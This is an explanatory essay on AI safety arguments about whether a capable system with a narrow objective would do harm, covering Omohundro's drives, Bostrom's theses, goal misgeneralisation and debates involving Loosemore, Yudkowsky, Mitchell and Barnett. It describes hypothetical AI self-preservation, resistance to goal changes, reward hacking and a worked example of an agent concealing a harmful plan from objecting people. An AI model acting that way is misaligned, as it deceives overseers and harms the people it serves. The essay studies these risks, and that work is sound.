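# Capability and goal-directedness: whether a capable AI system given a narrow objective would do harm

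## The argument from a narrow objective to harm

A long-running dispute in AI safety is whether a highly capable system with a narrow objective would do harm. A narrow objective specifies one thing to achieve and leaves out the other things people care about. The standard example is making as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and others have argued that a sufficiently capable system with such an objective would probably harm people in pursuing it, even if its makers meant well. Critics variously reply that a system clever enough to be dangerous would understand what its makers meant, that great capability need not come with goals, and that a system might not seek power even if power would be useful to it.

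### Agents, goals and utility

An agent is a system that acts to bring something about. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) counted neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms as agents if they choose actions likely to accomplish some goal, regardless of how they work inside. A chess program that picks its moves in order to win is therefore an agent. An agent need not be conscious, since "goal" and "pursue" here describe what a system does.

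A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. The chess program's final goal is to win, and capturing the opponent's queen is an instrumental goal that has no value if the capture leads to a loss.

Capability is what a system can do when it applies itself fully to a task, while goal-directedness is how far it uses its capabilities towards a goal. A gifted student who never finishes anything is highly capable but not very goal-directed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, makes a similar distinction when it says that people would lose control of a system only if it had sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them in harmful ways, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity.

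Economists describe preferences with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. A paperclip-maker's utility function might simply be the number of paperclips in existence. Where outcomes are uncertain, the agent can work out the expected utility of an action by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For an action a with possible outcomes o:

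EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. Suppose its utility, U, is the number of paperclips made. If one machine yields 100 paperclips for certain and another has an even chance of yielding 300 or none, the expected utilities are 100 and 150, so the agent picks the second machine. It would still pick the second machine if that machine also poisoned a river, because the poisoning doesn't change U.

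Omohundro expected advanced AI to resemble such a maximiser because departures from the pattern waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without becoming better off by their own standards. He argued that a system able to rewrite itself would have an incentive to find and remove such flaws, so long as the repair did not take too many resources.

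### Paperclips, drives and Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human minds at practically everything) whose only goal is to make paperclips. He suggested that a well-meaning team of programmers could produce one by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and would resist any attempt to change its goal. It would harm people because they are in the way and made of usable matter, even though it has no hostility toward them. The paper also mentions a partial remedy, similar to what critics later argued against the example. People could have the superintelligence work out what they really meant by a request, so that clumsy wording would do less damage.

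Omohundro came at the problem by asking what almost any advanced goal-seeking system would tend to do. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper published in conference proceedings the following year, called these tendencies "drives" and listed them roughly as follows:

- to model its own operation and improve itself;
- to make its goals explicit as a utility function, and to act rationally on them;
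- to protect that utility function from modification, and its measurements of utility from corruption;
- to protect itself from harm;
- to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro's example in the lecture was a chess robot. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so by its own measure almost any action that prevents this is worth taking. More computing power means better chess, so it would also try to break into other machines. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic, though some adult audiences did. His claim is conditional, since he described drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he concluded that designers must take great care.

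Four years after the lecture, Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) put the reasoning into the form that most later writers discuss. It states two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. This definition leaves out wisdom and moral insight, which makes the thesis much more plausible. He allows small exceptions. A very unintelligent system could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

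The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely anyone is to build a paperclip maximiser. Bostrom also claims that a system with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to create than one with human-like values, but that is a separate engineering claim and needs its own evidence.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis begins from the observation that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. He discusses five:

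- **Self-preservation.** An agent with a goal that reaches into the future can usually do more for it by still being there.
- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent that keeps its present final goal is more likely to act on that goal later.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning generally leads to better decisions. Bostrom is more guarded than Omohundro about how far this goes, since an agent with incoherent probabilities loses little if it never meets a shrewd bookmaker.
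- **Technological perfection.** Better technology gets more of what the agent values out of the same inputs.
- **Resource acquisition.** With advanced technology, an agent can turn matter and energy to almost any purpose.

Asking for a fixed number of paperclips may not stop an agent from acquiring more and more resources. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make 32. Once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the last, but an expected-utility maximiser would keep checking, and keep acquiring the means to check, if it had no better use for its time and checking had no relevant downside.

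Bostrom qualifies this argument. An agent may not try to gather resources if doing so would take more effort than they are worth, and rivals complicate the reasoning in ways he admits nobody fully understands. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can pursue a convergent instrumental goal without one. For example, people in modern societies file tax returns, though hardly anyone feels an urge to do so.

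### The argument in five premises

Put together, these ideas give an argument that runs from a narrow objective to harm:

1. A very capable system can have a narrow final goal.
2. It will pursue the objective as given, even where it can tell that people meant more.
3. It is goal-directed enough to plan for that objective.
4. Power and survival serve almost any goal.
5. It will therefore pursue power and survival, at people's expense.

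Premise 1 comes from the orthogonality thesis, and premise 4 from the observation at the start of the instrumental convergence thesis. Premise 5 is partly a conclusion, but it also includes a further assumption, because an agent could seek a little power by lawful means and hurt nobody.

Each step has opponents, or at least doubters. Some philosophers reject premise 1 because they hold that a sufficiently intelligent mind would grasp moral truths and that grasping them would move it to act. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore denies premise 2, and Rob Bensinger has defended it against him. The philosopher Adam Bales questions the view behind premise 3 that advanced systems behave like expected-utility maximisers. Premise 4 is harder to fault, and the main reservations about it here are the conditions that Bostrom himself attached. The philosophers J. Dmitri Gallow and Thorstad (2026), in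 *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, deny that premise 5 follows from the usefulness of power.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave a better-known argument for the wider worry, which has six premises: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) building systems with acceptable goals will be much harder than building flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the flawed systems will seek power over people; (5) this will scale up to the disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that would be an existential catastrophe. Unlike the five-premise argument, his covers economics and deployment, and it does not require the faulty goal to be narrow. Given that human-level general AI arrives, he assigned probabilities of 0.4, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.95 to premises 3 to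 6, each conditional on those before it, which multiply to about 10%.

### Three ways of giving an objective

The phrase "the objective as given" in premise 2 covers at least three procedures. People can write a utility function into a system's code, reward its behaviour during training, or tell it in words what to do. These procedures fail in different ways, so an argument that is sound for one may not hold for another.

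Omohundro's chess robot has a register that records how many games it has won. If the programmer writes a utility function that rises with the number in the register, the robot can increment the register without playing chess. Omohundro thinks that defining the function over actual games in the world would close this loophole, but the function would still cover only chess, so the robot would still have a reason to resist shutdown. The programmer has to put everything that matters into the function. A comment in the code explaining what the programmer intended would make no difference, because the system computes only with the function.

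Modern systems mostly get their behaviour from training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The designer may score the wrong thing, an error known as reward misspecification. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, collect several cases. One team wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, but the agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. Another agent earned points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Having people score the results does not reliably prevent such errors. An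 agent that people scored on how well it grasped a ball learned to hover its arm between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping.

Training can also go wrong when the reward is exactly right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) placed an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent was rewarded for opening chests but not for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting them was nearly always useful. The researchers then moved the agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys brought no reward and the delay lowered its time-discounted reward. The agent had acquired the instrumental goal of collecting keys because,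 in the training mazes, it went together with the intended goal of opening chests.

This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. In a new environment, the system still acts competently but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from incompetence with a statistical test. They compare the probability of the system's path τ if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, p_agt(τ), with its probability if it came from a "device", a policy with no goal, p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward but, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). The distinction matters for safety because an incompetent system causes accidents, while a competent one can use everything it has learned to pursue the wrong goal.

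The same researchers found a remedy that worked in at least one game, CoinRun. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training, so the agent learned to run right and often skipped the coin once the researchers moved it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But a designer has to know which features to vary, and in a maze experiment the agent kept heading for the usual corner even though its target had not always been there during training.

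Later work suggests that acquired goals can be consistent and can outlast the training that produced them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find a particular coloured shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, most of which had never been targets. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs, though the reward had not specified how to rank them. Features of the first target often still influenced the agents' choices after the second stage. These are small networks in 8-by-8 mazes, and neither they nor the key-collector posed a danger to anyone. But the results give reason to doubt the assumption that a trained system's goal is whatever its designers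 last rewarded.

For such a system, premise 2 needs rewording. The system may never have had the objective it was given, and it would pursue the goal that training left in it. The paperclip example has two readings. Many people took the story to be about an AI that someone had instructed to make paperclips, according to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whom the entry credits with first mentioning the idea, has since said he meant an AI that people try to give one goal, but whose internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to them.

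Instructions in words are the newest of the three procedures, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think they greatly reduce the risk. They discuss language agents, which use a language model to plan and act on an objective given in ordinary words. They argue that an agent told to put the red bricks on the blue ones will not flip a brick over instead, because its language model has enough common sense to distinguish flipping from stacking, and that an agent told to open chests will collect only as many keys as it needs. On these grounds they cut Carlsmith's 10% estimate to about 1.9% on a modest reading of their argument and about 0.05% on a bolder one. They stipulated the sizes of these cuts to make the reasoning concrete, so the figures depend on language agents being as much safer as they believe.

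An instruction given in words can still go wrong, because any short instruction leaves most things unsaid. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and the system gives every living person tumours so that it can run its trials more quickly. A language agent can also have faults that come from training, because the model at its core is a trained system. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, would also explain how to steal without getting caught. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give this as an example of goal misgeneralisation, because the model seemed to have learned to be helpful whether or not the help did harm.

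## Whether understanding an instruction implies doing what was meant

Premise 2 is that a very capable system will pursue its objective as given, even when it can tell that people meant more. Many people find this implausible because a machine that could outwit humanity would surely know that nobody who asks for happiness wants to spend their life on a drug drip. Most defenders of the premise agree that the machine would know this but doubt that the knowledge would change what it does.

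### The galaxy of smiling faces

An early round of the dispute concerned a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He wanted a superintelligence to have a built-in ability to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and to treat those signs as its reward. Yudkowsky criticised the idea in a book chapter circulated in 2006 and published in 2008. He imagined programmers training a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. The network might classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence that judged its success by this network could then do very well by filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

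Yudkowsky called this a technical failure, meaning that the code runs as written but does not do what the programmer thinks it does. Testing could easily miss the fault, because a weak system cannot make molecular smiley faces and can only get smiles from people.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that the story has an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. He pointed out that even simple networks can learn the difference. In a message to Yudkowsky, Hibbard added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build recognition more accurate than a human's, and that he had in any case moved on from the hard-wired version of his idea. Yudkowsky replied that the problem applied generally to supervised learning and reinforcement, the methods Hibbard proposed, and that Hibbard could not escape it by appealing to an unspecified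 better algorithm.

Hibbard pressed him to say whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. In the smiley-face story, the failure of intelligence is confined to the network that issues the machine's reward. The machine may have two representations of a smile. One is in its general model of the world, which improves as it learns. The other is in the reward network, which stays as the programmers left it unless something updates it. If the two are separate, the general model can represent human faces accurately while the network still gives reward for smileys. Hibbard's objection does hold against a design in which the machine's best perception also supplies the reward.

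In 2011 Yudkowsky returned to the example and argued that better perception would not be enough. Even if the programmers somehow excluded every molecular smiley and every microscopic smiling doll, the machine would still try to turn as much matter as possible into smiling human faces. Its detector would be working perfectly, but the programmers had wanted people to be happy, and a smile is only a sign of happiness. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes these passages at length.

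### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Loosemore sided with Hibbard and tried to turn his objection into a general argument. He took his main example from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had written that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Well-meaning designers tell a superintelligent system to make people happy, and it decides to put them on the drip by force.
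2. This plan conflicts with what the system knows about happiness, and the designers are telling it that the plan is a mistake.
3. The system also knows that its own reasoning can go wrong.
4. It could therefore carry on only if its design made it treat its conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
5. A system that knows it is fallible and must act as if it were infallible has a contradiction at its core.
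6. A mind that incoherent could not outwit humanity.

Loosemore supports step 3 by listing what any intelligent system would have to know about itself: its abstract concepts have blurred edges, new information can overturn its beliefs, its probabilities contain errors, and limited resources force it to cut its searches short. For step 6 he relies on the system's history. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version for an online forum, he argues that a machine that ignored an inconvenient truth on this occasion had more likely done so throughout its development, in which case it would never have become superintelligent. He stresses that he is holding the machine only to ordinary standards of consistency and not appealing to human morality.

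Loosemore blamed the scenarios on a design he called "Canonical Logical AI". Such a system stores its knowledge as explicit statements, reasons over them with logical rules, and has a separate module that holds its goals and calculates expected utility. He preferred "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements keep adjusting to satisfy weak constraints. Goals would work the same way as knowledge, so a large amount of context would affect every decision. He observed that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while the world's roughly seven billion people were general intelligences of the swarm kind. He predicted that a logical AI would notice the flaw in its design and rebuild itself to use swarm relaxation.

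Loosemore had published an earlier, shorter attack on what he called the "dumb superintelligence", which Bensinger answered in 2013. Loosemore complained that Bensinger had answered a different argument, that an AI too dumb to understand a request to be friendly would be too dumb to be dangerous. His own point was that people were imagining a machine that is wildly incoherent about happiness but brilliant about everything else, including how to stop people from switching it off, and that they should offer some proof that such a machine was possible. He is right that the arguments differ. Describing a machine that understands a request and ignores it is enough to refute the first. To answer Loosemore's own argument, a critic has to show that a machine could choose the dopamine drip without being incoherent.

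### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Bensinger's essay imagines someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up standing in a heap of ashes. The man reasons that this disaster is impossible, because the machine was smart enough to understand him, powerful enough to help, and not built to hate him. He overlooks the possibility that the machine understood what he meant but did not have that as its goal. What people want is a fact about the world, so a superintelligence's model of the world would include it. But its decision criterion, the rule by which it ranks plans, is separate from that model, and an accurate model does not force the criterion to refer to human wishes.

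Bensinger adds that programmers have to write the criterion for a "seed", an early system that will go on to improve itself, before they understand human values well enough to state them. The mature system may understand those values better than anyone, but it still acts on what the programmers wrote. To have the seed drop its original values once it is clever enough to know what friendliness is, they would have to put that instruction into code as well, with some test for what counts as friendly. A mistake in the test would carry over to the mature system.

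People can understand the process that made them without feeling any duty to serve its purposes. For example, people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not decide that contraception is abhorrent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this example in a research agenda that Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*.

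Russell gave much the same answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had said that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell replied that the program might well be aware of the problems, but would not count people's losses as problems if its goals left out the things they were losing. Russell calls this behaviour inevitable, but that is true only if the system optimises a fixed goal that omits something important and the best plan for that goal does damage. He interprets Brooks's case as meeting these conditions.

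A system can understand what people want without aiming for it. Suppose it predicts human disapproval perfectly but scores plans only by the number of smiling faces it expects. Disapproval then lowers a plan's score only if it reduces the expected number of smiles, as when people stop the plan and it produces none.

| Plan | Smiles if it succeeds | People who object | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
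| Better health care and shorter working hours | 5 billion | 2% | 95% | 4.75 billion |
| Surgery that fixes every face in a smile, announced beforehand | 8 billion | 99% | 10% | 0.8 billion |
| The same surgery, concealed until it is done | 8 billion | 99% | 80% | 6.4 billion |

The system chooses the concealed surgery. It understands what people want and knows that 99% of them would object. Their objections affect the score only through the chance that they stop the plan, so its understanding of people leads it to hide what it is doing. If it could not hide the surgery, the same rule would favour health care and shorter hours. Its designers might then see years of good behaviour and wrongly conclude that it shared their goal.

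Loosemore's argument does not apply to this system, because the system does not depend on a doctrine of infallibility. It can admit that its reasoning might be wrong, recheck its calculations and get the same answer. When the designers protest that the surgery is a design error, it can agree that the plan is not what they intended, though the plan is still correct by its score. It also has no reason to rebuild itself with a better goal, because that would lead to fewer smiles and so a lower score by its present measure. The fault would not have held back its development either, since a system that counts smiles can be as good at physics or persuasion as any other.

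A reader of Loosemore's forum essay raised this objection with an invented predicate, B001. If programmers define benevolence as B001 and build a machine to maximise it, the machine will maximise B001 even after it realises that people meant something else. Loosemore answered that the reader was only reciting the story that his paper had already refuted. Someone else accused him of equivocating between two meanings of "benevolence", the ordinary idea and whatever the code defines. That criticism seems right. Loosemore's contradiction is between two beliefs, and a machine with a bad goal need not have contradictory beliefs. He also said that he was discussing only designers who try in good faith to make a machine benevolent, but such designers can still write down the wrong predicate.

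Loosemore's argument is still a good one for systems whose objective depends on their own understanding of it. If a system's objective is the sentence "make people happy", and it tries to carry out the sentence as the speaker meant it, then the drip would be a mistake about meaning. The system would have overwhelming evidence against its interpretation, and a habit of ignoring such evidence would probably make it reason badly about other things too. Loosemore acknowledged at the time that nobody had built a general intelligence on the swarm model he favoured.

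Loosemore and Yudkowsky also disagreed about "checking code" that would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thought such a check an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anyone before asking. Yudkowsky seems to have had in mind a machine that maximises satisfaction, and so gains by altering the people whose satisfaction it measures, while Loosemore seems to have meant one that needs the consent of the programmers as they are now for any action, including rewiring them. Loosemore's design is plainly better, though someone still has to define consent so that a deceived or frightened programmer doesn't count as giving it.

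### Mitchell and Russell on the word "intelligent"

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has made a related objection that applies however the machine is designed. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, responded to Russell's example of a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by getting rid of all the people. She argued that nobody will be able to insert an objective into a generally intelligent machine in this way. Its objectives would develop with the rest of its intelligence, through its life in human society and culture, and its common sense, values and social judgment would temper how it pursued them. In her view, general intelligence cannot exist without these three qualities, though she acknowledged that she could not prove this.

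According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), she and Russell debated on a podcast in February 2021 the motion that the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks. In the summary by the Computing Community Consortium, a computing research body, Russell compared AI with a fixed objective to King Midas, whose wish turned his food and family to gold. A system that only maximises clicks on a web page gives no weight to anything else in the world.

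The forum post *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* reports Mitchell's view that a truly intelligent machine would grasp what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. She argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to complete some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be wrong to call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell replied that powerful systems could have beneficial or harmful goals, and that it seems very hard to capture what people mean by "good" in one objective fixed in advance.

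According to the post, Russell used "intelligent" to mean able to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many possible goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful and responsive to others. If that is their only disagreement, we can accept Mitchell's definition without affecting the argument from a narrow objective. That argument is about capability, and a machine could destroy a city in pursuit of a foolish goal whether or not we call it intelligent.

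However, Mitchell's op-ed also makes the stronger claim that a machine could not become good at dealing with the human world without acquiring human values. If so, the smile counter in the table could never exist. A hypothetical example can't refute this, because it is a claim about how minds develop. Fraudsters are some evidence against it, since they can be very good at working out what their victims want and use that knowledge to rob them. But fraudsters are still human beings with many ordinary values, so they show only that understanding is partly separable from goodwill. A commenter on the forum post suggested that Mitchell's reasoning may skip a step. A capable AI might well distinguish what people say from what they mean when it reads an instruction, but it does not follow that it would look for the same kind of discrepancy in its own basic goals and correct it, any more than a grown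 child who learns what their parents hoped they would want has to start wanting it.

### What language models changed

Language models let people argue about this question using real systems. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could usually follow requests as intended and give reasonable answers to ethical questions. Some people concluded that MIRI and Yudkowsky had been wrong, often citing his older essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

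In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky describes a fictional device, the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. In his example, your mother is trapped in a burning building. You show the device her photograph and set it so that the farther she gets from the centre of the building, the less likely it is to reset. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The device is also set to avoid any future in which you press its regret button, but a burning beam kills you before you can reach the button. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains all of human morality, because any value left out may be the one that mattered.

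In an October 2023 post, Barnett separated an AI's understanding of people from two further problems, and he did not accuse MIRI of thinking that AI would lack that understanding. The first problem is specification, which means producing a function that people can inspect and use, and that rates how good or bad any outcome is. The second is getting a system to care about that function. An AI that merely understands human values may not solve the specification problem, since it could lie about them or stay silent. Barnett argued that GPT-4 goes further, because people can ask it whether an outcome is good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's. He expected later models that also handle images to serve as an adequate "human value function", which designers could in principle connect to a system that maximises it.

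Barnett also argued that MIRI's researchers had once expected specification to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and he called it a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task. He took this as evidence that specification was easier than MIRI had said, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

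If Barnett is right, Bensinger's argument about timing is much weaker. Bensinger assumed that programmers would have to write the criterion before any system understood human values. But a system with a fairly good grasp of them arrived well before anyone had built a superintelligence, and developers can use it while designing its successors. They have already begun to do this, for example in Anthropic's constitutional AI, where a model judges answers against written principles and developers use those judgments to help train a model's behaviour.

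Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human wishes made this harder by complicating the target. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might use them if anyone could build it, but better bearings are no reason to expect that anyone will. In a note added to the wishes essay in 2024, he made a similar point about the essay's example, the Outcome Pump, which contains no AI and cannot take instructions in English.

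Barnett objected that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was answering, and his post supports him. Yudkowsky's reply is a strong argument against inferring from GPT-4's good answers that it has good goals. It bears less on Barnett's narrower claim that designers now have a usable statement of what people value. One participant on MIRI's side answered that claim directly, arguing that a short program could also tell an AI to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves any part of the problem. Others thought the comparison unfair because a person on the telephone would be slower than the AI and would lack the context for its decisions, while a language model could be part of the system and share its knowledge.

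Another commenter explained why a better model of the world might not help with preferences. Suppose that training tends to settle on the simplest goal that fits the training data, and let C(g | W) be the number of bits it takes to specify goal g to a system that already has world model W. If each extra bit halves the chance that training picks a goal, the odds in favour of some rival goal r over the intended goal h are

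2^(C(h | W) − C(r | W)) to 1.

If the intended goal took 1,000 bits to specify and the rival took 990 (both figures are invented), the odds would be 1,024 to 1 in favour of the rival. A much better world model might cut these lengths to 60 and 50 bits, making human values far easier to specify, but the odds would stay the same because the rival's length would fall by just as much. The argument depends on training favouring simple goals in this way, and nobody in the exchange measured the lengths. If language models shortened the specification of human values by more than they shortened the rivals', the odds of the intended goal would improve.

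Knowledge and criterion are also less separate in a language model than in Bensinger's seed. When developers train a model on human feedback, they commonly build a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer and then scores the main model's answers. Stephen McAleese, commenting on Barnett's post, noted that developers start the reward model from a pretrained language model, so it should contain what that model knows. The smile detector in Yudkowsky's story had no such knowledge. But a reward model learns from people's choices, so it can pick up their mistakes, as happened when people favored a robot arm that only appeared to be grasping the ball.

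### Goals stated in words

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini want the system's understanding to be part of how it acts. In the language agents they describe, a program keeps the agent's goals, beliefs and plans in a file as ordinary sentences and passes the relevant ones to a language model, which works out what to do next. One such agent, in a simulated town, began the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking neighbours for their votes. Designers can add limits, such as an instruction not to harm humans, the same way they state the goal. These agents are close to the kind of system for which Loosemore's argument works, because the goal has no effect until the model interprets it, and an absurd interpretation would be a failure of the same common sense the agent uses for everything else.

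The agent's weak point is the language model inside it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider an advanced model that has developed its own goals. When asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, it writes a plan that secretly serves those goals. They think this is unlikely, because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and the model does not learn while the agent is running. To pursue a long-term scheme, it would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. They also suggest having an older, more trusted model rate how dangerous each plan is before the agent acts.

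Of these answers, a readable memory and a second model that checks the plans are still useful. But developers now train language models to work as agents and tell them which tools they control, so it is no longer safe to assume that a model has no information about how its outputs will be used. Training on agent tasks also brings back the reward, and with it the errors that written goals were supposed to avoid. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected companies to have a reason to invest in reinforcement learning, because language agents would do worse at tasks that need know-how or experiment. A reader of the forum version also worried that the safer designs would be too slow to compete. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim is also limited to people losing control of AI, as Kirk-Giannini stressed in a later reply to a critic who was concerned about deliberate misuse.

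Even an agent that faithfully does what people meant will meet situations their instructions weren't meant to cover. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a language agent in charge of a mining submersible, out of contact on the sea floor, that discovers an unknown, apparently intelligent form of life which the mining is harming. They admit there is a real danger that the agent would keep mining, though they think a human crew might do the same. Its operators never considered this case, so the agent could understand the instruction perfectly and still not know what to do. It would need to care about what the operators would want if they knew, or about the creatures themselves.

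### Evidence that would decide the matter

The smile counter shows that a system can understand people and disregard what they want. But hardly anyone now builds a general-purpose AI by writing its utility function by hand, so defenders of premise 2 also have to show that ordinary training produces systems that understand their instructions but don't follow them, and that developers would fail to notice and correct this fault before such a system became dangerous. Yudkowsky's distinction between prediction and preference identifies where the fault could arise, but not how often it does.

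Their critics have to show that a model acts on its understanding of what was meant, as well as using it to answer questions. This must hold even when a shortcut scores better than the intended behaviour, and when the model has reason to think nobody is checking. Researchers have begun to test this by giving models tasks where they can tell what was meant but would gain by doing something else.

Good behaviour alone is hard to interpret, as the smile counter without a way to hide its plans illustrates. The same difficulty affects confident claims that a well-behaved model does not share human preferences. One commenter on Barnett's post asked what evidence anyone had that GPT-4 merely predicts those preferences without sharing them. Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, was willing to say that current language models do care about people's preferences, but he doubted that they do so robustly.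 By this he meant that the concern would have to generalise correctly, hold up when a system optimises much harder, and not compete with other things the system cares about. He said he would change his mind if, for example, users could not trick a model into breaking its rules even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs.

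## Whether intelligence limits what a system can want

Premise 1 is that a very capable system can have a goal that nobody would admire, as the smile counter does. It rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. People who argue about the thesis often mean different claims by it, and some are much easier to defend than others.

### Possible, buildable or likely

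The weakest claim is that a highly intelligent mind with a narrow goal is logically possible. Bostrom defends this version, but notes that giving a superintelligence whatever goal one likes may still be hard in practice. A stronger claim is that engineers could build such a mind. The strongest, which does not follow from the other two, is that the methods companies use to train AI would probably produce one.

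People can easily confuse what a highly intelligent system could want with what it is likely to want. In defending the orthogonality thesis, the researcher Stuart Armstrong seems to have meant that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his wording more naturally suggests that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation.

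How much the argument needs depends on its conclusion. If the conclusion is only that a very capable system with a narrow objective would probably do harm, it is enough that someone could build such a system. A forecast about real AI also needs the probability that training produces a narrow goal:

P(harm) ≥ P(narrow goal) × P(harm | narrow goal)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a narrow goal would lead to harm 80% of the time. If training produces such a goal in half of cases, the risk of harm is at least 40%. If it does so in one case in a thousand, narrow goals add only 0.08 percentage points to the risk. We cannot work out how often training produces such a goal just from knowing that it is possible.

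However, the forecast does not require all goals to be equally likely. Training could strongly favour goals that resemble ours and still leave a serious risk if many of those goals omitted something important. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis in this modest way. Training a system to reason very well about means doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

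Bostrom supports the possibility claim by drawing on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, knowledge by itself could never give a machine good goals. The thesis could still be true if Hume was wrong, because a machine might have a desire strong enough to override any motivating beliefs, or it might become highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

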